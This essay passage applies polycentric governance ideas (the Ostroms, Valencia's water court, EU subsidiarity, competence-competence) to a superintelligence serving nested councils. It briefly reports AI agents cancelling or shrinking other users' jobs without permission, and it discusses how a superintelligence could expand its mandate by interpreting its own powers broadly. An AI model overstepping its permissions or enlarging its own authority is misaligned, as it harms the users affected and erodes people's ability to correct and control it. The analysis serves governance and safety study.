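They also separated providing a service from producing it. After the suburb of Lakewood became a city in 1954, it decided what policing it wanted and bought it from Los Angeles County, which sold the service by the patrol car. Cities with such contracts could also do the work themselves or, for jobs such as street sweeping, hire private firms, and this competition pushed the county to respond to its customers. A superintelligence could produce services for every village as the county did for these cities, but a village with no other possible supplier would not have the same leverage.

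Los Angeles had earlier used its water supply to absorb its neighbours. The city built the first aqueduct to bring in distant water, and adjoining areas that wanted some had to join the city and give up their own governments. A region that controlled the supply of computing power could require its villages to give up their governments in the same way.

In *Polycentricity* (Ostrom, 1972), Vincent Ostrom listed what a polycentric system needs to perform well. Each unit of government should match the scale of the effects it deals with, units should cooperate where all of them gain, and they need a forum for resolving their conflicts. He added that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules that hold the units together. The system lasts only while no single set of decision makers dominates all the others.

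### The farmers of Valencia

Elinor Ostrom asked whether people could manage a shared resource without central government control or private ownership. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation canals, where it is hard to keep users out and what one person takes is no longer available to others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users would ruin such a resource unless outsiders imposed a solution. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) described communities that had avoided this for centuries under rules they made themselves.

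Little rain falls around Valencia, Spain, so farmers rely on canals from the Turia River. Eighty-four farmers met at a monastery in 1435 to write down who had rights to water from two canals, how they would share it in good and bad years, and what fines rule-breakers would pay. When water is low, as it usually is, farmers take turns in a fixed order from the head of the canal to its tail. Each may take as much as the crops need without wasting any, but a farmer who isn't ready must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water come first, and officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may have the water.

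Cheating is easy to notice under this system. Farmers waiting for their turn work near the canal, where they can see what the person ahead is doing. Paid guards patrol the canal, and the farmers watch the guards. The syndic, the canal's elected chief, must farm land on the same canal and can lose the job for dividing the water unfairly.

Fifteenth-century records of fines from a similar system at Castellón suggest how well this worked. About 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all, and the records show about 200 thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers stole only about 3% of the times they could have. The fines were usually a few pennies, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the records again.

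Seven of Valencia's canals share a water court, which has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The canals' syndics are the judges, but the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. The others apply that canal's own rules. After the session, the syndics can meet again to decide matters that concern all seven canals, such as when to begin low-water procedures.

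### Eight principles and their evidence

Elinor Ostrom found eight general features of long-lived systems, which she called design principles, but no single set of rules that all the systems shared. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, compared her principles with 91 later studies and 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. The table gives the share of cases in which a community managed its resource successfully, calculated from the review's counts.

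| Principle | Success where present | Success where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 79% | 8% |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 71% | 36% |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 80% | 0% |
| 2b. Benefits are in proportion to contributions | 92% | 10% |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help change them | 74% | 27% |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 76% | 14% |
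| 4b. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves | 96% | 20% |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise | 65% | 25% |
| 6. Users have quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts | 76% | 25% |
| 7. Outside governments accept the users' right to organise | 68% | 30% |
| 8. Governance has several nested layers | 68% | 36% |

Some of these percentages rest on few cases. Only five cases lacked rules that fitted local conditions, for instance, and many reports didn't mention every principle. The figures are also correlations, and institutions can result from trouble as well as cause it. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards once their forests were in trouble. Still, the 91 studies supported the principles on average, and the harshest criticism came from nine that were mainly theoretical.

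The two principles about relations between levels had the weakest statistical association with success, and the result for nested layers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. This is a reason to be cautious about designs that depend on nesting, including the one below.

Two forests in Nepal show why outside recognition matters. Cox and colleagues report that the municipality of Dhulikhel banned people from taking anything from its forest, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always gathered. Local authorities paid the guards. Few people obeyed the ban, and by the end of the study users were taking too much timber. In Jylachitti, households paid for two guards themselves and supervised their work.

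In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Elinor Ostrom notes that policy analysts often find no legal documents for shared property systems that users have organised themselves, and so conclude that no system exists. A superintelligence that took instructions only from registered councils could make the same mistake in every village at once. It should ask people what rules they already follow before it helps anyone replace those rules.

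Nesting matters because resources cross boundaries. Farmers on one canal can agree on turns to draw water, but to share a river they need the cooperation of farmers on the other canals. Cox and colleagues extend the principle to links between neighbouring groups at the same level, which can provide some of the same coordination without a higher authority.

### Instructions, guards and appeals

Suppose ten villages share a river, and a deferring superintelligence runs their pumps, schools and clinics. Each village council instructs it on the village's school. A river council, with members from all ten villages, instructs it on how much water each village may draw, and humanity as a whole instructs it on reserved matters. Each body's instructions count only within its own area of authority, so if the river council tried to change a syllabus, the system would refuse. In the chain of command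 that OpenAI uses for its models, by contrast, a higher rank can override a lower one on almost anything.

The villages also need secure computing power. Elinor Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong breaks ownership into five rights: to enter a resource, take from it, manage it, keep others out and sell any of these rights. Many communities have looked after a resource for generations without the right to sell it. A village could likewise hold its share of computing power without the right to sell it, so that one council couldn't sell what later councils need to govern.

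Monitors should answer to the villages. Each village could elect a few residents to inspect records of what the system did and why, with help from an AI built by a different organisation. Getting residents to care may be the hard part. Valencia's farmers watched the canal because they were standing beside it and needed the water. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that communities manage a resource better when they depend on it. If machines made water plentiful, few people would read the records, and the villages might have to make monitoring compulsory, like jury service.

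Penalties could rise from a private warning to a notice to the other villages, then a fine, and then a season in which the river council controlled the offender's pumps. They should relate only to the offense, so a village that took too much water would never lose its clinic.

Valencia's low fines let a farmer whose crop was dying take water out of turn, pay a few pennies and face some embarrassment. The system could make theft impossible by locking the pumps, but that would remove this option. For small, reversible offences, the system should often report the breach instead of preventing it. This approach fails for reserved matters such as a first launch of self-replicating probes, where a warning would come too late.

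The people involved in a conflict would first try to settle it themselves. If they couldn't agree, representatives of the uninvolved villages would hear the case and apply the rules of the village where it arose, as Valencia's syndics do. The region would step in only when two villages' rules clashed or someone claimed that a village had violated a right that every level must respect. This way, an appeal would not automatically replace local rules with regional ones. A separate authority would need to settle disputes about which level a matter belongs to.

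### Local stewards and custom packages

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has proposed something similar under the name "6-Pack of Care". Tang imagines many local AI stewards, called *kami* after the spirits of Japanese tradition, each serving one community or place with a fixed scope and budget. A river's steward would have no authority over the forest. Larger systems could bring stewards together temporarily but could not set permanent policy. People would settle problems locally where possible and could contest decisions, audit them or leave. In one example, a city's chatbot handles claims for flood relief, and residents can see how it used their words and correct it.

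A forest steward that allowed logging could fill the river with mud, so the forest and river stewards would need a shared rule about the slope between them. Critics also object that an AI without such limits would outcompete those that have them. Tang replies that people can shape technology so that defence is easier than attack. That might work, but someone would have to keep defence easier everywhere, so the local stewards would depend on at least one global rule.

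OpenAI worked with ROOST, a group that builds online safety tools, to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges content against a policy a community has written in plain language. Members can revise the policy without retraining the model. This makes it easier to apply Elinor Ostrom's third principle, that people affected by rules should be able to help change them. But the community still has to decide who may change the policy and who hears appeals, or moderators could write a rule that silences their critics.

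In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think safety rules can work under some central control, but that a central definition of the good life would become paternalistic or authoritarian, because the relevant knowledge is local and people disagree.

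One proposal is a market in middleware, software that adapts a general model to particular users. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community's council might set how strict its AI agents are. Licensed private regulators would audit the results, and standing teams, like those that respond to cyberattacks, would keep testing how the agents behave.

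A customer choosing between packages has less say than a Valencian farmer who helps elect the syndic and revise the rules. Laukkonen and colleagues partly address this by suggesting cooperatives whose members write their own norms and can split off if they disagree. Children can do neither, and a homeschooling package could give them a tutor that never mentions other ways to live, so some protections would have to come from outside the market.

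### The same model in every village

Valencia's farmers, guards and syndics could check one another because one person's mistake or dishonesty didn't spread to the rest. If the same superintelligence keeps a village's accounts, audits them for the region and advises the court, a single fault in it can affect all three tasks.

Suppose the village's system and the region's auditor each miss 10% of errors. An error gets past both 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if they are copies of the same model. Buying from two companies may not help much if their models learned from similar data. If half of each model's misses come from shared faults, about 5% of errors get past both.

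Copies can also interfere with each other without making any factual mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents could complete up to eight jobs, but too many agents tended to choose the same option. Groups of OpenAI's Sol completed 6 jobs on average when no agent received a number, 5.1 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Groups using Google's Gemini improved to the same level, but agents using Anthropic's Haiku always made the same choice, whatever number they got. Giving each copy a different random number can therefore stop some copies from choosing the same option, but it wouldn't correct a false belief they all shared.

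Sharing one model also threatens Vincent Ostrom's condition that nobody should dominate every centre. Anyone who could secretly retrain the model could influence every council at once, even though a deferring superintelligence has no policy of its own to impose. The villages could hold separate copies and refuse updates until their own monitors had tested them. Using one design to carry out decisions and another to check them would be safer still.

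### When everyone has their own agent

Separate AIs can also fail by working against each other. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one AI agent serving several users with a team of agents, one for each user. They tested up to five leading models in 77 scenarios across four settings where people shared something scarce. The settings were researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers competing to get fixes into a software release, urgent patients needing places in a full clinic, and friends or travellers making a group order or booking.

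The single agent did better in all four. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request, such as wanting only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

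The teams failed for different reasons. When they shared the computing budget, larger groups left more of the work undone. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading the message containing the request. Teams used the computing budget much better when they could talk, but in the clinic, where agents shared patients' notes, silent teams did as well or better with nearly every model.

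The remedies are evidence against Gargantua, although these results seem to support it strongly. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions. In the software release, Opus 5 agents who all knew the order of priority also beat the single agent, even without a leader. For group orders, letting only one agent check out was no better than trying again. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a retry alone.

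Villages can therefore keep separate agents if they share procedures, which is what Vincent Ostrom meant by a general system of rules. Larger groups may need more than shared procedures. With the computing budget, a leader told to rank jobs by value helped teams of every size, but the teams beat the single agent with four or eight users and not with sixteen. A leader could also be limited to one matter, as the river council is.

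The researchers had already decided how much each job in the experiments was worth, an advantage that politics lacks. A single agent that ranked a village's clinic above its neighbour's school would be making a political choice, however efficiently it used the budget. A high total score can also hide unfair treatment. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. More capable agents would probably remember to read their messages, but people would still have to tell them whose needs came first.

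### From canals to the climate

Elinor Ostrom drew her principles from fairly small groups using local resources, and the researchers Fikret Berkes and Oran Young questioned whether those principles would work for much larger groups. Cox and colleagues couldn't test this because they reviewed only community-based systems, but they thought that fair sharing of costs, ways to settle conflicts and nested layers would probably still matter at larger scales. Eight billion people can't monitor one another as farmers sharing a canal can, and most of them will never meet. A superintelligence could do some of that monitoring, but it couldn't replace the trust between neighbours who expect to need each other again.

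In a 2010 paper on climate change, Elinor Ostrom argued that people needn't wait for a single global treaty, because cutting emissions also brings local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Households, cities and states therefore have reasons to act early, and their experiments can show others what works and build trust for larger agreements. She didn't think local efforts would be enough by themselves, because factories might move to places with weaker rules and some governments would leave the work to others.

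Her argument applies when each contribution helps on its own. If ten regions emit equal amounts and nine of them halve their emissions, the total falls by 45%. If nine regions refuse to launch self-replicating probes but the tenth launches them, the nine refusals achieve nothing. For reserved matters, many independent centres can still advise and monitor, but they cannot share the final decision.

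## Who decides which level a matter belongs to

Suppose a river council that serves ten villages orders their schools to teach children to save water, based on good evidence that the lessons would cut water use by 3%. The villages answer that the council has no authority over schools. A superintelligence that serves the council and the villages can't obey both. If the council has the last word, it can treat almost anything as a question about water. If each village has the last word, a village can declare its pumps a matter of local farming and take as much water as it likes.

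Lawyers use the term competence-competence (from the German *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*) for the authority to settle disputes over which level should decide a matter. Someone has to apply any test that assigns decisions to levels, and whoever applies it can enlarge their own share of the decisions.

### Where the chain of judges ends

An independent judge could hear the case, but someone would then have to decide how far the judge's authority goes. Thomas Hobbes raised this problem in *Leviathan* (1651) against people who wanted to put the sovereign under the law. He argued that anyone able to judge and punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a third to judge him, and so on without end. Hobbes concluded that every state must have one authority that nobody may judge.

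The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered a better way to stop the regress in *The Concept of Law* (1961). On his account, the most basic rule of a legal system, which determines what counts as law, exists because judges and officials follow it in practice, not because a higher authority gives it force. Such a practice can divide the final say among several bodies. It can even leave open who has the final say, as long as no dispute requires an answer.

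Superintelligence would make it harder to leave this question open. When two courts disagree today, police officers, clerks and bankers may have to choose which one to obey, though the courts often back down first. If one system carries out most public decisions, it needs a rule for what to do when two bodies give it conflicting orders. Whoever writes that rule has competence-competence, the power to decide who has authority over what, even if the constitution gives that power to somebody else. A rule to change nothing until the two bodies agree would favour whichever body prefers the status quo.

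### Europe's yellow cards

The European Union has only the powers that its member states conferred on it in the treaties, and changing the treaties takes the agreement of every state. Formally, then, the states together hold competence-competence, the power to decide who has which powers. But the Union shares many of its powers with the states, and in those areas a state may legislate only where the Union hasn't. The European Commission, which proposes the Union's laws, is the first to judge whether its own proposals respect subsidiarity.

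The European Commission has to give reasons when it proposes action at EU level. Its *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) defends a proposal on information services for river shipping on the ground that more than 75% of the EU's inland navigation crosses a border. Sweden's parliament still objected. The report defends the EU's space programme on the ground that no country could achieve significant results alone. A superintelligence available to every country would weaken the argument about space but not the one about shipping, because ships would still cross borders.

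Since 2009, national parliaments have had eight weeks to object to a draft EU law by sending a "reasoned opinion". Each parliament has two votes. If the objections carry a third of all votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, they trigger a "yellow card". The Commission must then review the proposal, but it may keep, amend or withdraw it. An "orange card" takes a majority of the votes and gives the EU's legislators a quick way to reject the proposal.

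| Year | Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on strikes that affect cross-border business | 19 of 54 | 18 | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European public prosecutor | 18 of 56 | 14 | The Commission kept it, and 20 states went ahead in 2017 |
| 2016 | Equal pay for workers posted abroad | 22 of 56 | 19 | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

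The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counted three yellow cards and no orange cards by November 2025. It also found little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response to reasoned opinions.

Even the one success is doubtful. According to Rost, the Commission said it withdrew the strike law because national governments didn't support it, not because it accepted the subsidiarity objection. The legal scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat found that the parliaments had mostly objected to the proposal's content. Most of the parliaments that objected in 2016 were in central and eastern Europe, where firms profited from sending workers west at lower wages. People who dislike a decision have a reason to claim that it belongs to somebody else, so any arbiter will hear many such claims.

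A committee of national and European parliamentarians has asked for national parliaments to have ten weeks instead of eight to object to a draft, and for the yellow card threshold to be lowered to a quarter. According to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*, the Commission opposes the lower threshold. AI could ease the time pressure by reading every draft and preparing an objection on the day it appears. But the Commission could prepare its reply just as quickly and would still be free to keep the proposal.

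Some governments want a stronger check. In October 2026 the leaders of Belgium, Germany and Italy called for an "emergency brake" on EU bureaucracy. It would let the European Council, where national leaders meet, intervene as a last resort. The Brussels Times' *Belgian, Italian and German leaders unite to call for 'emergency brake'* (2026) notes that the leaders did not explain how the brake would work.

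The Union's Court of Justice could also enforce subsidiarity, but it annulled no law on that ground in the three decades after the Maastricht Treaty, so legislators who stretched the test had little reason to fear it. According to the European Parliament, the early-warning procedure has led to only two court cases, and the judges found no violation in either. They have been stricter about conferred powers. In 2000 they annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising because the Union had used its power over trade between states to make health policy. Judges can compare a law with a list of powers more easily than they can predict whether 27 states would have managed without it, so on subsidiarity they usually accept the legislators' forecast. The lack of annulments may also mean that governments block the worst proposals before they become law.

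### A lower court claims the last word

In May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court went further than any yellow card. The European Central Bank had bought more than two trillion euros of government bonds to push inflation up towards its target. German citizens complained that purchases on this scale were economic policy, which belongs mainly to the member states. The EU's court had upheld the programme in 2018. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that this ruling was so poorly reasoned that it did not bind Germany. They also held that the bank had exceeded its powers by failing to show it had weighed the effects on savers, house prices and the wider economy. Unless the bank supplied that reasoning within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

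The bank supplied documents, the German parliament said it was satisfied and the purchases continued. The Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. The German court never withdrew its claim to judge the limits of the Union's powers.

The argument for that claim is that if the Union has only the powers its states gave it, its own court shouldn't be the sole judge of what those powers are. But 27 national courts could read the same treaty in 27 ways. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, whose independence from the government was in serious doubt, ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution.

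The German judges had leverage because officials at their country's central bank would have obeyed them. A village court would have similar leverage over a superintelligence only if the system had a rule to stop when the court told it to.

### How a limited mandate grows

In his April 2026 paper, Rost asks whether a superintelligence could hold a limited public office, such as watching for threats to human survival or checking that states keep a treaty. Lower levels would keep every power they hadn't handed over. People could suspend or dissolve the office, and would have to reauthorise it periodically. Rost assumes that the system tries to carry out its mandate. A superintelligence in such an office would still be a level that governs, unlike one that defers to people, but a deferring system could become a governing one by small steps.

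Rost describes three ways in which the mandate would expand, and each needs a different remedy:

- *Voluntary delegation.* Legislatures see the system doing well and hand it more work. Every transfer is lawful, but together they leave the lower levels with little to do. Rost's remedy is a constitution that makes such transfers difficult.
- *Crisis.* In a pandemic or a financial collapse, the system acts beyond its mandate, the action works, and people approve it afterwards. Rost would write crisis rules in advance.
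- *Unclear boundaries.* Problems overlap, and a system that is very good at finding connections will find many reasons to step into neighbouring fields, as the river council did with its lessons. An independent body should rule on the boundaries.

The second way is already familiar in Europe. In 2025 the European Parliament objected when the Commission based an €800 billion defence plan on a treaty article that is meant for emergencies and leaves Parliament out of the decision.

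Rost tests the office against six requirements and finds lasting problems with four. He thinks institutional design could solve two of these, the expanding mandate and the danger of relying on a single system, because courts already enforce limited mandates and several systems could check each other. He concludes that the other two, legitimacy and freedom from domination, need new political theory. If legitimate rule requires reasons that citizens can follow, a new committee won't help when the reasoning is beyond any human mind. A committee also wouldn't close the gap in ability that threatens people's freedom. Rost expects the remaining requirements, accountability and willingness to accept correction, to depend mostly on technical progress.

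His optimism about mandates needs a qualification, which he partly supplies. A mandate's limits have to hold even when the system can show people how much better off they would be without those limits, so they depend on whether the system accepts correction. If a superintelligence truly defers to people, it will accept correction, and crisis powers and boundary rulings should be manageable. Voluntary delegation remains just as dangerous, because the system breaks no rule by taking over when a village council asks it to.

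### Six possible arbiters

Every arbiter has biases and makes mistakes, so it is useful to compare who would gain from each one's mistakes and who could correct them.

| Arbiter | Who gains when it errs | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of powers | Whoever acts first on matters the list omits | Those entitled to amend the list |
| A court | Often the level that appoints the judges | Later judges, or a constitutional amendment |
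| A veto for lower levels | Local majorities, and places that pass costs to others | Mainly the places that used the veto |
| An assembly of all humanity | The worldwide majority | A later assembly willing to give up power |
| The superintelligence | Possibly itself or its makers | People, if they notice the error and can still overrule it |
| Extrapolated wishes (CEV) | Whoever chose the method of prediction | Nobody, unless living people keep a veto |

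A fixed list of which level decides what works until something unforeseen turns up. Canada's constitution of 1867 gave the federal government authority over telegraph lines between provinces but could not mention radio. In 1932 a court in London had to decide who controlled broadcasting, and it chose the federal government. Superintelligence would probably produce new technologies much faster than people could amend the list, so a court is also needed to decide cases the list doesn't cover.

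James Madison admitted in 1788 that the court deciding disputes between the American states and the federal government would be federal. He thought this better than letting the two sides fight. Federal judges don't always favour the federal government, as *Lopez* shows, but the choice of judges still matters. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler proposed a European council for such disputes, made up mainly of judges from the member states' constitutional courts. The villages could likewise send their own judges to sit with one from the river council.

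A veto would give lower levels more protection, but they might use it against their own members. In 1854 a Wisconsin judge declared a federal law on returning escaped slaves unconstitutional, and the state's highest court agreed. A century later, southern legislatures claimed a similar power to resist school desegregation. A veto on water would also let the village at the head of the river ignore the nine below it.

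An assembly of all humanity has the best claim to represent everyone, but it gains power whenever it wrongly treats a matter as reserved. It should therefore write the list of reserved matters, and a separate court should decide whether a particular act falls under that list.

Under CEV, people's extrapolated wishes would also determine who decides what. This is attractive because the regress would end with people themselves. But someone must first choose whose wishes to predict, and Yudkowsky chose everyone alive, so the predicted wishes of all humanity would settle the village's case. Mistakes would also be hard to challenge, since officials could tell any villager who objected that she would agree if she knew more. Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the result and veto it but not change it. Each village could have such a veto over the loss of its own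 powers, but living villagers would then be deciding, as they do under a system that defers.

### The superintelligence as judge

A superintelligence might be the fairest available judge between a village and a region, because it has no seat on either council and no career to advance. It could hear both sides the same afternoon and explain its ruling to each. People could also test whether it favours one level in ways they can't test a human judge. For example, they could give it a thousand old disputes with the names removed, or with the larger and smaller parties swapped. If it passed, villages might reasonably trust it more than judges the region appointed.

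These tests would help less with disputes over the system's own role. Suppose a council may choose a syllabus and the system may settle "technical details". If the system decides what counts as a detail, it gains control of more of the syllabus each time it interprets the term broadly. A slight tendency to prefer decisions it can make well would be enough to cause this, even if the system had no aim of gaining power. Human courts also rule on their own jurisdiction, but they depend on other people to carry out their rulings, whereas the system could carry out its own.

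*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, under which legislators and judges have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow, and must be especially explicit when it hands over a major question. For decades, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that gave it power. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 because it decided this gave agencies too much freedom. People have at least as much reason not to let a superintelligence decide what its own mandate means.

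Judges can also check how an agency reached a decision that they couldn't have made themselves. They ask whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, and they reject plausible reasons it invented later. Caputo hopes that by studying an AI's internal workings, researchers could check its reasons more thoroughly than anyone can check an official's. This would require methods that reveal what drives the AI's decisions, since its written explanation may not.

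A sensible division would let the superintelligence rule first on disputes between human levels of decision-making, with an appeal to human judges. In disputes about its own powers, it could give evidence but would have no vote. Wisconsin's Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2016, when it allowed judges to consult a computer's estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending but not to let the estimate determine the sentence. Rost questions whether advice can remain only advice when the adviser is vastly more capable. It would help if judges, like those voting on reserved matters, formed their own view before asking for advice.

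### Burdens of proof

Subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a decision up, but an arbiter also needs to know how heavy that burden is. Let *p* be the probability that a matter really belongs at the higher level, *M* the harm of moving it up by mistake, and *L* the harm of leaving it by mistake. Moving it up does less expected harm when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, which means when

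*p* > *M*/(*L* + *M*).

Suppose that wrongly giving the river council control of lessons would do 3 units of harm, because the villages would struggle to get it back, while wrongly leaving lessons to the villages would do 1 unit of harm by wasting water. The council should have to show that its claim is at least 75% likely to be right. For the first launch of self-replicating probes, wrongly leaving the decision to one group might be 999 times as harmful as wrongly giving it to humanity. A probability above 0.1% that the decision belongs to humanity would be enough, so in practice the burden of proof falls on the group that wants to launch alone.

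The formula doesn't show who should estimate *p*, and a superintelligence could write an impressive case for almost any transfer. The arbiter should therefore ask which outsiders the decision harms, whether that harm depends only on their dislike of other people's choices, and why a price or an agreement wouldn't be enough. Both sides should have equal help in making their case. The river council would probably fail on the last question, since it could limit each village's water and let the village decide how to save it.

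### Expiry and the right to take powers back

Even a careful arbiter will sometimes move a matter up by mistake, and such mistakes accumulate if nothing ever comes back down. If 2% of the remaining local matters moved up each year, higher levels would hold 64% of the originally local matters after fifty years, and eventually nearly all of them. If lower levels also took back 8% of the transferred matters each year, the higher levels' share would settle at 20%, because 2% of the 80 matters in every hundred that are still local equals 8% of the 20 that have moved.

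Expiry dates are one way to bring powers back. Rost describes the Roman dictator as having full authority in an emergency, but for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The limit worked while other Romans could enforce it, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar, who controlled the army, became dictator for life.

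The people who gave up the power should therefore decide whether to renew it. England's Parliament has used this method since 1689, when it made a peacetime army illegal without its consent and then gave that consent for only a short time. Parliament must still renew the law behind Britain's armed forces every five years. If the river council could renew its own authority over pumps, an expiry date would do little to limit that authority.

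Expiry dates can also restrain lower levels. Canada lets a province pass a law despite certain constitutional rights, but the exemption lapses after five years unless the province renews it. Quebec used this power in 2019 for a law that bars some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work, and renewed it in 2024. The five-year limit gives voters an election in which to reconsider. It gives much less protection to a religious minority that will lose that election too, so some individual rights should have no such exemption.

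A right to take powers back can apply before any expiry date. EU states can recover a single power by changing the treaties, but only if all of them agree. Britain recovered its powers in 2020 by leaving the Union, a drastic step for a state that wants only one power back. Villages could set a separate rule for leaving each agreement. If they bought school equipment jointly, any village could withdraw after a year's notice, because the others would lose little. Withdrawing from the water agreement would hurt the villages downstream, so it should require their consent or a ruling from the court.

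A village that hasn't run its own school for thirty years may have nobody who knows how to do it. Superintelligence would make this much less of an obstacle, because the system that had helped the region run the school could immediately help the village. But the village's right to take the school back would be of little use unless it also got back the money and computing power that had gone to the region along with the job.

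Reserved matters need a different expiry rule. Permission to launch probes should expire, but the ban on launching without permission should stay in force even if the assembly fails to renew it on time, because a one-week lapse could be long enough for a launch.
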